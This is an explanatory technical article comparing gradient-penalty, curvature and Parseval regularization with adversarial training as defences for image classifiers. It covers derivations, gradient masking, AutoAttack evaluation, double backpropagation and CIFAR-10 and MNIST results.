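# Gradient, curvature and Parseval regularization as cheaper alternatives to adversarial training

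## Adversarial training and why a cheaper route was sought

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can cause a misclassification. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model is attacked throughout training and learns to classify the altered images correctly. Few defences have held up as well, but it is slow. Gradient, curvature and Parseval regularization need less computation. They add a penalty or a constraint to ordinary training so that small changes to the input make only small changes to the output. Researchers disagree about how much protection these methods give, and in particular about whether they match adversarial training only when the attacker is limited to very small changes.

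### What the attacker may change

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example using two classifiers, the model and a human annotator. The altered image changes the model's answer but not the human's, and stays within a set distance of the original as the human perceives it. Nobody can compute this perceived distance directly, so researchers measure the change in pixel values instead. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change they allow, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it.

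The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation that changes all of them by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, but the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is only 0.5. With that budget, the attacker can change one value by about 127 levels or every value by a little over 2.

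A network is robust at an input x, for a budget ε, if its prediction stays the same under every perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. There are infinitely many such perturbations, and any attack tests only a few of them.

### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L(θ, x, y) being a number that grows as the model's answer to x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

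min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack: find the permitted change that hurts most. The outer minimization is training against that worst case. If the maximum really is small at some input, no permitted change can do much damage there, whatever method an attacker uses. But the inner problem has many local maxima and nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so everything depends on how well one approximates it.

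The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes the input gradient ∇ₓL, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, and makes a single step of full size along its sign:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which returns any point that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest point inside it.

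Suppose adversarial training with PGD uses a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. For each training step, the program draws a batch of images and shifts each to a random point within its budget. In each attack step, it runs the network forwards and backwards with the weights fixed to find whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It moves every value 2 levels in the direction that increases the loss, then clips the result so that no value lies more than 8 levels from the original or outside the valid range. After the tenth attack step, it computes the gradient with respect to the weights on the altered images and updates the network once.

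Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that this approximation is good enough. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many separate maxima with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

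Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the inner attack loop. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as a step of ordinary training, so training with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, early efforts occupied dozens or hundreds of GPUs for more than a week. Taking fewer attack steps reduces the computation but can leave the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps and measured how far the loss departed from a straight line within the perturbation budget. The departure was of the order of 10 with one or two steps, and of the order of 0.1 with four or more. Networks trained against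 too weak an attack had learned a highly nonlinear loss surface, which made weak attacks fail but did not stop stronger ones.

### A bound on the attacked loss

If long attack loops smooth the loss, one might try to smooth it directly. A simple inequality says what there is to smooth. Hold the weights fixed and write ℓ(x) for the loss at x. Close to x the loss roughly follows a straight line, ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x), and whatever the line misses goes into a remainder r(ε). For every perturbation within the budget, then,

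ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + r(ε)

The attacked loss is at most the clean loss, plus a gradient term, plus the remainder for non-linearity.

The star marks the dual norm. Multiplied by ε, it gives the most an attacker could raise the loss if the loss were exactly linear. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack shifts every value by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, as FGSM does. The gain is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack follows the gradient, and the gain is ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Many small derivatives can add up to a large gain. If each of the 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255 can raise the linear part of the loss by 0.96, while an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.5 can raise it by only 0.28.

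Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, define the remainder as the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its linear prediction anywhere in the input space. Qin and colleagues instead use the largest gap between the two, in either direction, around one image, and call it γ. For a smooth loss, the remainder grows with the square of ε and in proportion to the curvature, while the gradient term grows linearly with ε.

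With a suitable loss, the inequality can be used to test whether an image is safe from attack. Finlay and Oberman use the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, which is negative exactly when the model answers correctly. If the right-hand side is below zero, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. A robust network thus needs to combine a wide margin on the clean image with a small gradient and a small remainder. The remainder is practical to compute exactly only for the simplest networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling and describe the result as a heuristic measure of robustness.

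The substitutes for adversarial training differ in which part of the inequality they act on. Gradient penalties shrink ‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ at the training images. Curvature and local linearity penalties shrink the remainder, although the method of Qin and colleagues also penalizes part of the gradient term. Parseval networks, whose layers are kept close to orthogonal during training, constrain both terms together by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change of its input. If the loss has Lipschitz constant K, then ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + K · ε, with no remainder. This bound is loose because K depends on the steepest point anywhere in the input space, and Finlay and Oberman point out that such a bound can be poor even for a network with a small constant.

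### Gradient masking

The inequality also shows how a worthless defence can look good. In a simple example, the input is a single brightness value and the budget is 8 levels in either direction. Around the data point the loss is low and almost flat, tilting down very slightly to the right. One level to the right it starts to climb steeply, and from three levels onwards the model answers wrongly. The gradient at the data point is tiny and its sign points left, so FGSM jumps 8 levels to the left and finds no error. PGD, if it starts at the data point, reaches the same place in smaller steps. A random change within the budget, however, would land between 3 and 8 levels to the right, and fool the model, about three times in ten. The gradient term is close to zero here, and the remainder accounts for the rise in loss.

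This is gradient masking: adversarial inputs still exist, but the gradients do not lead to them. Something similar happens in real networks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks. They found spurious curvature right around the data points, which made one-step attacks on the network produce harmless perturbations. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) measured the change during training. Early in single-step training, FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does, but later, at 8/255, there is a large gap between them.

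Large class scores can also mask a network's gradients, without any unusual geometry. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the model's confidence toward 100% and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss toward zero, which computer arithmetic eventually rounds to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD was ineffective for this reason. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the attack work.

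In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes a checklist for detecting it: gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones, more iterations and a larger perturbation budget should both help the attacker, and an attacker with an unlimited budget should always succeed. A model that violates any of these expectations may be masking its gradients.

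The difficulty is acute for methods that make gradients small on purpose, because a gradient penalty acts on the same quantity that FGSM and PGD follow. If those attacks fail, the loss may be flat across the whole budget or only at the data point, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Finlay and Oberman concede that in networks built from ReLUs, the common piecewise-linear units, the loss can rise quickly after a very small change even though the local gradient is small. Testing a claim of robustness based on small gradients therefore requires strong attacks with many steps and different loss functions, as well as attacks that don't use gradients.

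### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It can only flatter the model, because an attack that fails has not shown that no adversarial input exists. For comparisons between defences the choice of attack therefore matters a great deal, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take that choice away from the people who propose the defence. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

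- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- the same procedure aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's output scores and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models without a random component and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but a defence based on an activation that passes on only the largest values in a layer fell from 52.4% to 18.50%. On that defence, FAB found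 no adversarial inputs, the two PGD versions reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. On other models a gradient attack was more effective than Square Attack, so gradient-free attacks are a necessary check but can't replace the others.

### Where adversarial training stands now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Late in 2020 its best CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 reached 65.87%, while a network with ordinary training classified 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest of which dates from 2024, and gives these as the leaders:

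| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use MeanSparse, a step that thins out a model's internal features after training. Robust models are still less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel finds that they lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 3.5 points at ℓ2 0.5, compared with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. About half of the architecture matches across the leaderboard are only approximate, however.

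A method that needs less computation has to be compared with adversarial training of the same network on the same data, under the same attack and at the same perturbation budget. The leading figures are not a fair comparison because they partly reflect larger networks and additional training data. In the 2020 ranking, one architecture reached 65.87% with extra data and 57.14% without it.

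## Penalizing the input gradient: derivation and computation

For a very small perturbation budget, the gradient term in the inequality accounts for nearly all the damage an attack can do. Gradient regularization adds that term to the training objective:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖∗ ]

When the loss is linear in the input, the worst perturbation has a known formula, so the maximization over perturbations is no longer needed. Training reduces the clean loss and the size of its input gradient at each training image, without searching for an attack.

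### Which norm, and whether to square it

Suppose an input has two pixels, the gradient of the loss is (3, −1), and ε = 0.1. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second, each by 0.1. The loss rises by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation can have a length of at most 0.1, and the attacker does best to move along the gradient, changing the pixels by about 0.095 and −0.032. The loss rises by 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. Random noise does much less harm. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the four possible changes in the loss are 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, which average to zero.

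*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proves the general rule that, to first order, an attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual norm appears only because the attacker can match the change in each pixel to the gradient at that pixel, so that the contributions add up instead of cancelling.

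The ℓ1 norm of the gradient sums a contribution from every input value, so it depends on the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of ReLU networks with random initial weights, this norm grows as the square root of the number of input values, almost regardless of the architecture. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the norm would start out about seven times as large. In their experiments, this growth persisted after both ordinary training and PGD training, but weakened as the regularization became stronger. A gradient penalty therefore works against a tendency that standard initialization gives the network before training.

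Many implementations penalize the squared gradient norm instead of the norm. Finlay and Oberman derive the square by changing the attacker's constraint. The usual budget allows any perturbation up to a fixed size and none beyond it. They object that this fixes a scale, since a model may have no adversarial inputs within the budget but many just beyond it. They instead subtract a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(2t) from the attacker's gain, where a larger t penalizes large perturbations less. If the loss is linear, moving a distance s in the best direction increases it by s · ‖∇ℓ‖∗ and incurs a penalty of s²/(2t). The best distance is t · ‖∇ℓ‖∗, and the net gain is (t/2) · ‖∇ℓ‖∗².

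Curvature changes the weight on this penalty but not its form. If the loss can exceed its straight-line prediction by at most ½Cs², where C is the largest curvature anywhere in the input space, the attacker's net gain is at most

s · ‖∇ℓ‖∗ + ½Cs² − s²/(2t)

and the maximum over s is (λ/2) · ‖∇ℓ‖∗², with λ = t/(1 − tC). This is Proposition 3.1 of Finlay and Oberman. With t = 0.05 and C = 10, λ is 0.1, twice its value for a straight-line loss. As t approaches 1/C the weight grows without limit, because the curvature then raises the loss as fast as the cost rises. In practice nobody knows C, and one simply tunes λ. (Two constants in the paper need correcting. It gives the remainder as Cs², but the stated λ requires ½Cs², and it gives the weight of the unsquared penalty as the reciprocal of the budget, where the first-order term gives the budget itself.) The proposition also assumes that the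 model and the loss are twice differentiable, which is not true of the ReLU networks in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments.

The unsquared penalty pushes every image's gradient down equally hard, while the squared penalty pushes in proportion to the gradient's size. The squared penalty therefore acts mostly on images where the loss is steepest and has little effect where it is nearly flat.

### Adversarial training as a penalty

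The derivation also runs backwards, from training on attacked images to a gradient penalty. An early form of FGSM training used the average of the clean loss and the attacked loss:

½ · L(x) + ½ · L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Substituting the first-order rise into the second term gives the right-hand side. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state this for any attack norm and its dual. In the two-pixel example, the penalty adds 0.2 to the loss. The result holds only if the loss is differentiable, the clean and attacked images have equal weights, the attack is recomputed for the current model at every step, and the budget is small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate. If the program trains only on attacked images, as Mądry and colleagues do, the penalty's weight is ε instead of ε/2. At a budget of 8/255, the linear approximation can be inaccurate, as the gap between FGSM and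 PGD in single-step training shows.

For one particular loss function, adversarial training is a regularizer at every budget, with no approximation. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, build on an earlier theorem about classifiers for two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The classifier's output u(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance |u(x) − y|. For an image of class 0 the loss is u(x) itself, and the worst attack raises it to the highest value that u takes within the budget. For class 1 the worst attack lowers u to its minimum. The attacked loss is therefore the clean loss plus one of two terms:

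- for class 0, max u − u(x);
- for class 1, u(x) − min u,

with the maximum and minimum taken over the budget around x. The average of these terms, divided by ε, is the adversarial total variation. It measures how far the output can move per unit of budget, so it includes whatever bends the function makes on the way, and computing it takes the same search as adversarial training. Only as ε shrinks to zero does it turn into an average of gradient norms.

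Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend this limit to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs that learn from a finite sample. They let the number of images and hidden units grow while ε and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink at matched rates. The trained networks then approach, along a subsequence, a classifier with the lowest achievable clean risk. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest sum of the average dual norm of its input gradient and a measure of its complexity. In this limit, adversarial training acts as a gradient penalty that chooses between equally accurate classifiers. But the theorem applies only as ε shrinks to zero, and for losses such as cross-entropy, Lunk and colleagues call their objective only loosely equivalent to adversarial training.

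Linear regression shows the size of what the gradient penalty leaves out. Let the model predict w·x, with error r = w·x − y and loss ½r². An ℓ2 attacker can increase the error by at most ε‖w‖, so the attacked loss is exactly

½(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖²

The input gradient of the loss is r·w, so the middle term is the gradient penalty and the last term is the remainder. With w = (3, −1) and r = 1, the gradient is the same as before. At ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.32 and the remainder is 0.05. At ε = 1, they are 3.2 and 5, so the penalty accounts for less than half of the increase in loss.

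*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyzes gradient descent on this attacked loss, with Gaussian data and a large number of inputs. Up to constants that do not depend on the dimension, the risk evolves as in least squares with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, where the penalty's strength and the learning rate both adapt during training. If training converges, it ends at the solution of a ridge regression (least squares with a fixed ℓ2 penalty). The result accounts for the attack exactly, but only in a model whose input gradient always points along the same line.

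### Double backpropagation

To train with the penalty, one needs its derivative with respect to the weights, and the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels. Drucker and LeCun dealt with this in the early 1990s by double backpropagation. They penalized the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, and their aim was better accuracy on new data, not resistance to attack. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, sets the procedure out as four sweeps through the network:

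1. The forward pass computes every layer's values from the image, and then the loss.
2. The backward pass starts from the loss and works down to the pixels, multiplying at each layer by the slopes of the activations and by the transposed weights. It yields the input gradient, whose norm gives the penalty.
3. A third sweep differentiates the penalty with respect to the input gradient and carries the result back through step 2, from the first layer up to the last. It picks up the effect of the weights as multipliers in the backward pass.
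4. A fourth sweep runs from the last layer down to the first. It picks up the indirect effect of the weights, which also determined the activations and the prediction error that step 2 used.

The first two sweeps together behave like a single network of twice the depth, and the last two are ordinary backpropagation through it.

With a single weight w, the two effects are easy to separate. Let the prediction be wx and the loss ½(wx − y)². The input gradient is g = (wx − y) · w, and the penalty is ½g². For w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1, the error wx − y is 1 and g is 2. When w changes, g changes at a rate of 1 through the multiplier w, which the third sweep computes, and at a rate of w · x = 2 through the error, which the fourth sweep computes. The derivative of the penalty is g times the sum of these rates, or 2 · (1 + 2) = 6.

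In a real network these are mixed second derivatives, one for every pair of a pixel value and a weight. A CIFAR-10 image and a network of ten million weights give about 30 billion of them, but they don't have to be computed individually. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), current software records the backward pass as a graph of its own, reduces the gradient to a single number, and runs a second backward pass from that number. The full calculation takes about twice as many layer operations as an ordinary training step.

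A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. No unit switches on or off within some region around any image, so the class scores there are affine functions of the pixels and their gradients are constant. The gradients jump at the edge of the region. Training can still reduce the penalty because it varies with the weights, and Etmann argues that the jumps matter little in practice because averaging over a batch smooths them.

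It also follows from this calculation that penalizing the gradient of the raw class scores gives the biases of a ReLU network no training signal, even though the biases help determine where units switch and therefore where the loss bends. Penalizing the gradient of the loss does give the biases a signal, because the softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) depends on the scores themselves, but that signal contains no information about how close the next switch is.

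### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second differentiation by measuring the slope with a small step. For each image, the program finds the input gradient g by an ordinary backward pass and rescales it to a direction d = g/‖g‖₂ of length 1. It then treats d as a constant, evaluates the loss at x and at x + h·d, and uses

( (ℓ(x + h·d) − ℓ(x)) / h )² ≈ ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₂²

as the penalty. One more ordinary backward pass gives the derivative with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks they found this about 50% faster than double backpropagation. For defence against ℓ∞ attacks, they replace d with sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values. The quotient is then close to ‖g‖₁/√N, and the constant factor disappears into λ.

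The finite-difference approximation has an advantage over the exact gradient because it also reflects how the loss bends within the step. The quotient equals the slope at x plus ρ/h, where ρ is the amount by which the loss at the end of the step exceeds its linear prediction from x. Suppose that along d the loss rises with slope 0.1 for a distance of 0.005 and then with slope 50. Double backpropagation penalizes only the slope of 0.1. With h = 0.01, the finite difference gives a slope of about 25, so removing the bend lowers the penalty. Finlay and Oberman therefore describe the method as an indirect control on the non-linearity of the loss.

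That control extends only a short distance from the image. If the bend in the example lies 0.02 from the image instead of 0.005, the finite difference gives 0.1, the same as the exact gradient. The step of 0.01 used in the paper's experiments is one fiftieth of the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10. In the ℓ∞ version, it changes each colour value by about 0.05 of a brightness level, compared with the 8 levels that an attacker may use. The step also tests only one direction, and if the loss curves downwards along it, ρ is negative and the finite difference understates the slope.

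The measurements in the paper are nonetheless better than so short a step would suggest. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman estimated the remainder at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the image:

| CIFAR-10 network | Average gradient norm (ℓ2) | Estimated remainder at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
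| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

So the stronger penalty made the loss about as close to linear as adversarial training did, measured at fifty times the distance of the training step. These are sampled estimates and may miss rare sharp bends. The paper also doesn't include a network trained by exact double backpropagation for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the finite step and how much from the gradient penalty itself.

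FGSM training can also be seen as a finite-difference gradient penalty. If the step δ follows the sign of the gradient and uses the full perturbation budget, the difference ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) is the increase in loss under FGSM. Training on FGSM images therefore penalizes this difference without squaring it.

### Loss gradients and class gradients

The penalties so far apply to the gradient of the loss. Others apply to the gradients of the class scores f₁, f₂, …, which the network computes before the softmax. Jakubovitz and Giryes in 2018, and Hoffman and colleagues in 2019, proposed regularizing the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are these gradients. A common measure of its size is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries. Hein and Andriushchenko's earlier cross-Lipschitz penalty, from 2017, applies to the differences between the class gradients and came out of their work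 on formal robustness guarantees.

A short calculation connects the three. For the cross-entropy loss, with pᵢ the probability that the model gives to class i and y the correct class,

∇ₓL = Σᵢ pᵢ · (∇fᵢ − ∇f_y)

The loss gradient is a sum of differences between the gradients of class scores, each weighted by the probability of a wrong class. If two classes' scores have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is 10. Most of that comes from the first pixel, which raises both scores equally and so can't change the decision. The difference between the gradients is (0, 2), which has a squared norm of 4 and includes only what affects the decision. The loss gradient has length 1 when the wrong class has probability 0.5, and length 0.02 when it has probability 0.01.

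A Jacobian penalty therefore restrains some harmless variation, but it still applies when the model is confident, whereas a loss-gradient penalty nearly vanishes on the images the model classifies most confidently. The loss-gradient penalty needs only one double backpropagation per image, while the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian needs one per class. Etmann shows how to save about a third of that work in ReLU networks by merging the final passes for all classes. A faster approximation multiplies the transposed Jacobian by one random unit vector and penalizes the length of the result.

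### A penalty without input gradients

All these methods differentiate with respect to the input at some point. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, show that a regularizer can do without it. A ReLU layer sets the negative entries of a vector to zero, and for a given input this is the same as removing the vector's component along one direction v:

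ReLU(z) = z − v(v·z)

For z = (3, −4, −3), the direction v is (0, 0.8, 0.6), and the result is (3, 0, 0). We can compute v from values already available in the forward pass. Making this substitution at every activation splits the network into a fixed affine map and a correction that depends on the input. In a network of L layers, the correction varies along at most L − 1 independent directions in input space.

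The penalty acts on the output side of that correction. At each layer, the program takes what the ReLU removed and passes it through the remaining layers without their activations, which gives a vector φ of changes in the class scores. It adds γφ to the scores, with γ drawn at random between −1 and 1, and penalizes any difference between the result and the model's original output. The method does not search for a harmful perturbation, and its directions do not depend on the correct label. They are directions in which the network amplifies changes, and they may not point toward the nearest wrong answer.

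Johnson and Rim tested the idea only on MNIST, small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The directions do seem to matter there. AutoAttack fooled an undefended network on 28.01% of the images, but on only 9.20% after they removed the perturbations' components along seven of these input directions. Removing seven random directions reduced the rate only to 25.42%. The network trained with their method matched one trained with 40 PGD steps for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, and one trained with three steps up to 2%, but it fell behind at larger budgets. These matches are weak evidence for the method, since an undefended network still classified 98.63% of the images correctly at 2%.

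### Small gradients without robustness

A network can meet a gradient penalty in ways that leave it as easy to attack as before. Finlay and Oberman trace them by rearranging the Lipschitz bound to give the smallest perturbation that could succeed. If ℓ₀ is the loss at which the model's answer may become wrong, and K is again the Lipschitz constant, then

‖δ‖ ≥ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / K

A lower K helps only if the gap in the numerator does not shrink with it. For example, one version of defensive distillation, an early defence, raises the temperature of the softmax by dividing all the class scores by a large constant. This makes the gradients small, but it also moves all the outputs towards 1/N, where N here is the number of classes, so the gap shrinks too. The opposite version lowers the temperature towards zero. The outputs then approach 0 or 1, and the Lipschitz constant grows without limit at the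 boundary between classes, even though the function is flat almost everywhere else.

Both effects appear in a two-class example with linear scores. Let the correct class lead by 2, let the gradient of that lead have length 2, and multiply both scores by a constant:

| Multiplier | Lead of correct class | Probability of wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Length of loss gradient | Distance to a wrong answer |
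|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 | 1 |

Scaling the class scores up or down can shrink the loss gradient without changing the distance to a wrong answer. Ordinary training discourages small scores, because they keep the cross-entropy loss high, but it doesn't discourage large ones. Once the model classifies an image correctly, larger scores reduce both the loss and the gradient penalty. Only misclassified training images limit the scores, because a larger multiplier raises both terms on them, and a network that fits its whole training set has no such images. A penalty on the Jacobian, or on differences between class gradients, does discourage large scores, because a multiplier of 10 raises the gradient of the lead from 2 to 20.

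The loss can also be flat at the image and bend upwards a short distance away, as in the single-pixel example of gradient masking. The finite-difference penalty can miss this bend even when it lies well within the step h. When the gradient is exactly zero, Finlay and Oberman's algorithm also sets d to zero, so the penalty is zero. When the gradient is tiny but not zero, d follows its direction, which may lead away from the bend.

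The penalty acts only at the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients differed markedly in size between training and test images. They suggest that, away from the training set, networks may return towards the steep gradients they had at initialization. They also observed that training further after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy but severely damage robustness, because the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients.

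## How robust gradient-penalized networks are

### First tests, with weak attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez say in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that they were the first to analyse how well double backpropagation works as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on simple images from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They penalized the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient and compared the results with training on FGSM images with perturbations of size 0.3.

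Ross and Doshi-Velez got their best results against transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and tries it on another. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better against these attacks for perturbations up to 0.3, and the gradient penalty was generally better for larger ones. But transferred attacks are a weak test because they don't use the gradients of the network being attacked. When the attacker used the penalized network's own gradients, the defence did much worse, and Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that their models "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". They measured accuracy only under single-step attacks.

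In a pilot study, 11 people looked at MNIST images that an attack had altered until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. They agreed with the wrong answer in 16.4% of cases for the gradient-penalized network, compared with 2.0% for an undefended network. To fool the penalized network, the attack more often had to make the image resemble the target digit. The study did not include an adversarially trained network.

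Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made a more even comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one network, with six convolutional layers and ReLUs, using ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, adversarial training on one-step attacks or seven-step PGD, and the cross-Lipschitz penalty, each at various strengths. They then attacked every network with PGD. At a given clean accuracy, networks trained with gradient penalties were about as robust as those trained with either form of adversarial training, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths. The choice between penalizing the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms made almost no difference, because the two norms rose and fell together across the networks.

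The attack budget in this experiment was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10. For perturbations this small, the gradient term should account for most of the attack's effect. The first-order derivation therefore predicts the match, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues present it as a test of that approximation, not as an argument for one defence over another.

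### CIFAR-10 at two budgets

Finlay and Oberman tested larger perturbations. Their CIFAR-10 networks were ResNeXt-34s, a type of residual network, with ReLUs. They penalized the squared ℓ1 norm, estimated by finite differences, and compared the results with seven-step adversarial training at two budgets. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified:

| Training | Clean images | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
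|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 |

At 2/255, the network trained with the stronger penalty is 1.7 points behind the best adversarially trained network, a gap that could be due to chance with 1,000 test images. At 8/255, it is 12.7 points behind the network adversarially trained for that budget, which is the proper comparison. Finlay and Oberman write that adversarial training is better by about 5 points at both budgets, but at 8/255 this is true only of the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which leads by 4.8 points.

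However, the adversarially trained network misclassifies 16.33% of clean images, compared with 9.02% for the penalized network. Finlay and Oberman tried only two penalty strengths, one ten times the other, and the stronger one cut the error at 8/255 by nearly 12 percentage points. An even stronger penalty might have closed some of the remaining gap in robustness but lowered clean accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare at equal clean accuracy.

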